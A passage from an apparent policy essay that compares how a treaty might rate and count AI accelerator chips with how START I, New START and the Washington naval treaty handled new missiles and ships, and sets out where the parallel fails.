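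New chip models would need a rule like the one for new missiles. A treaty could use the highest speed that any sample has reached in a test, but chip tests, unlike missile flights, can't be seen from outside the country. A minimum based on die area would help, because a maker would gain much less by shipping slowed chips and speeding them up later. If a new chip had to count for at least 40 percent of the H100's TPP per square millimetre, the H20, which uses the H100's die design, would count as about 6,330 TPP instead of 2,368.

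The parties could allow a lower value for a chip if its maker had permanently disabled part of it, which would be equivalent to destroying a missile's warhead platform. A firmware limit that could be removed would not qualify.

### Where the parallel fails

Missiles change more slowly than AI chips. START I listed 18 existing types and allowed each side at most two new ones with a fundamentally new front section. In 2010 the United States planned to keep the Minuteman III and Trident II for another 20 to 30 years, according to Pifer. Nvidia, by contrast, went from the H100 to Rubin in about four years and sold several variants in between. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years, which would be far too late for chips.

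A treaty could leave new ratings to a standing committee, but the committee needs the power to decide. Under New START, a party that saw a new kind of weapon emerging could only raise the question in a joint commission. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may immediately change the size limit for unmonitored clusters, for up to 30 days. It can't change the definition of an H100-equivalent this way, and either the United States or China can veto its proposals.

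A country could therefore block an unfavourable rating for its own new chip. A high default value that applies from the first day would solve this. Under START I, the highest flight-tested number applied to new front sections until the parties agreed on them. With a high default, the chip's maker would want to supply the data for a more accurate rating.

The Iran deal avoided the problem by forbidding new types of centrifuge, which worked because Iran had no large centrifuge business to lose. Banning new accelerator designs would stop competition in one of the world's most valuable industries.

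The other difference is that most of what a fab makes is for civilian use. Under START I, every long-range missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, where monitors at the gate could count some of them. Only about one in ten of TSMC's advanced wafers went to the leading AI chip designers in 2025. The Washington treaty did deal with civilian ships. In peacetime, it let owners strengthen a merchant ship's decks for guns of up to 6 inches but banned any other preparation to arm it. A shipyard inspector could see the difference, whereas Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips.

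One proposal is to measure the total computing power of a cluster, whatever chips it contains. This doesn't work for a production declaration, because chips leave the packaging plant before they are installed in a cluster. The declaration needs a threshold for each chip, and designers could make chips that fall below it.

An inaccurate fixed value would also matter more for chips because they have civilian uses. The United States could accept a count 2.7 times its real number of warheads because it did not want to deploy more. But if the PCIe version of the H100 had to count as a full H100, almost a quarter of the allowance it used would be wasted, and Nvidia would ask for a separate value. Every other company with a cut-down model could ask for the same. Baker also expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they give AI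 security a low priority.
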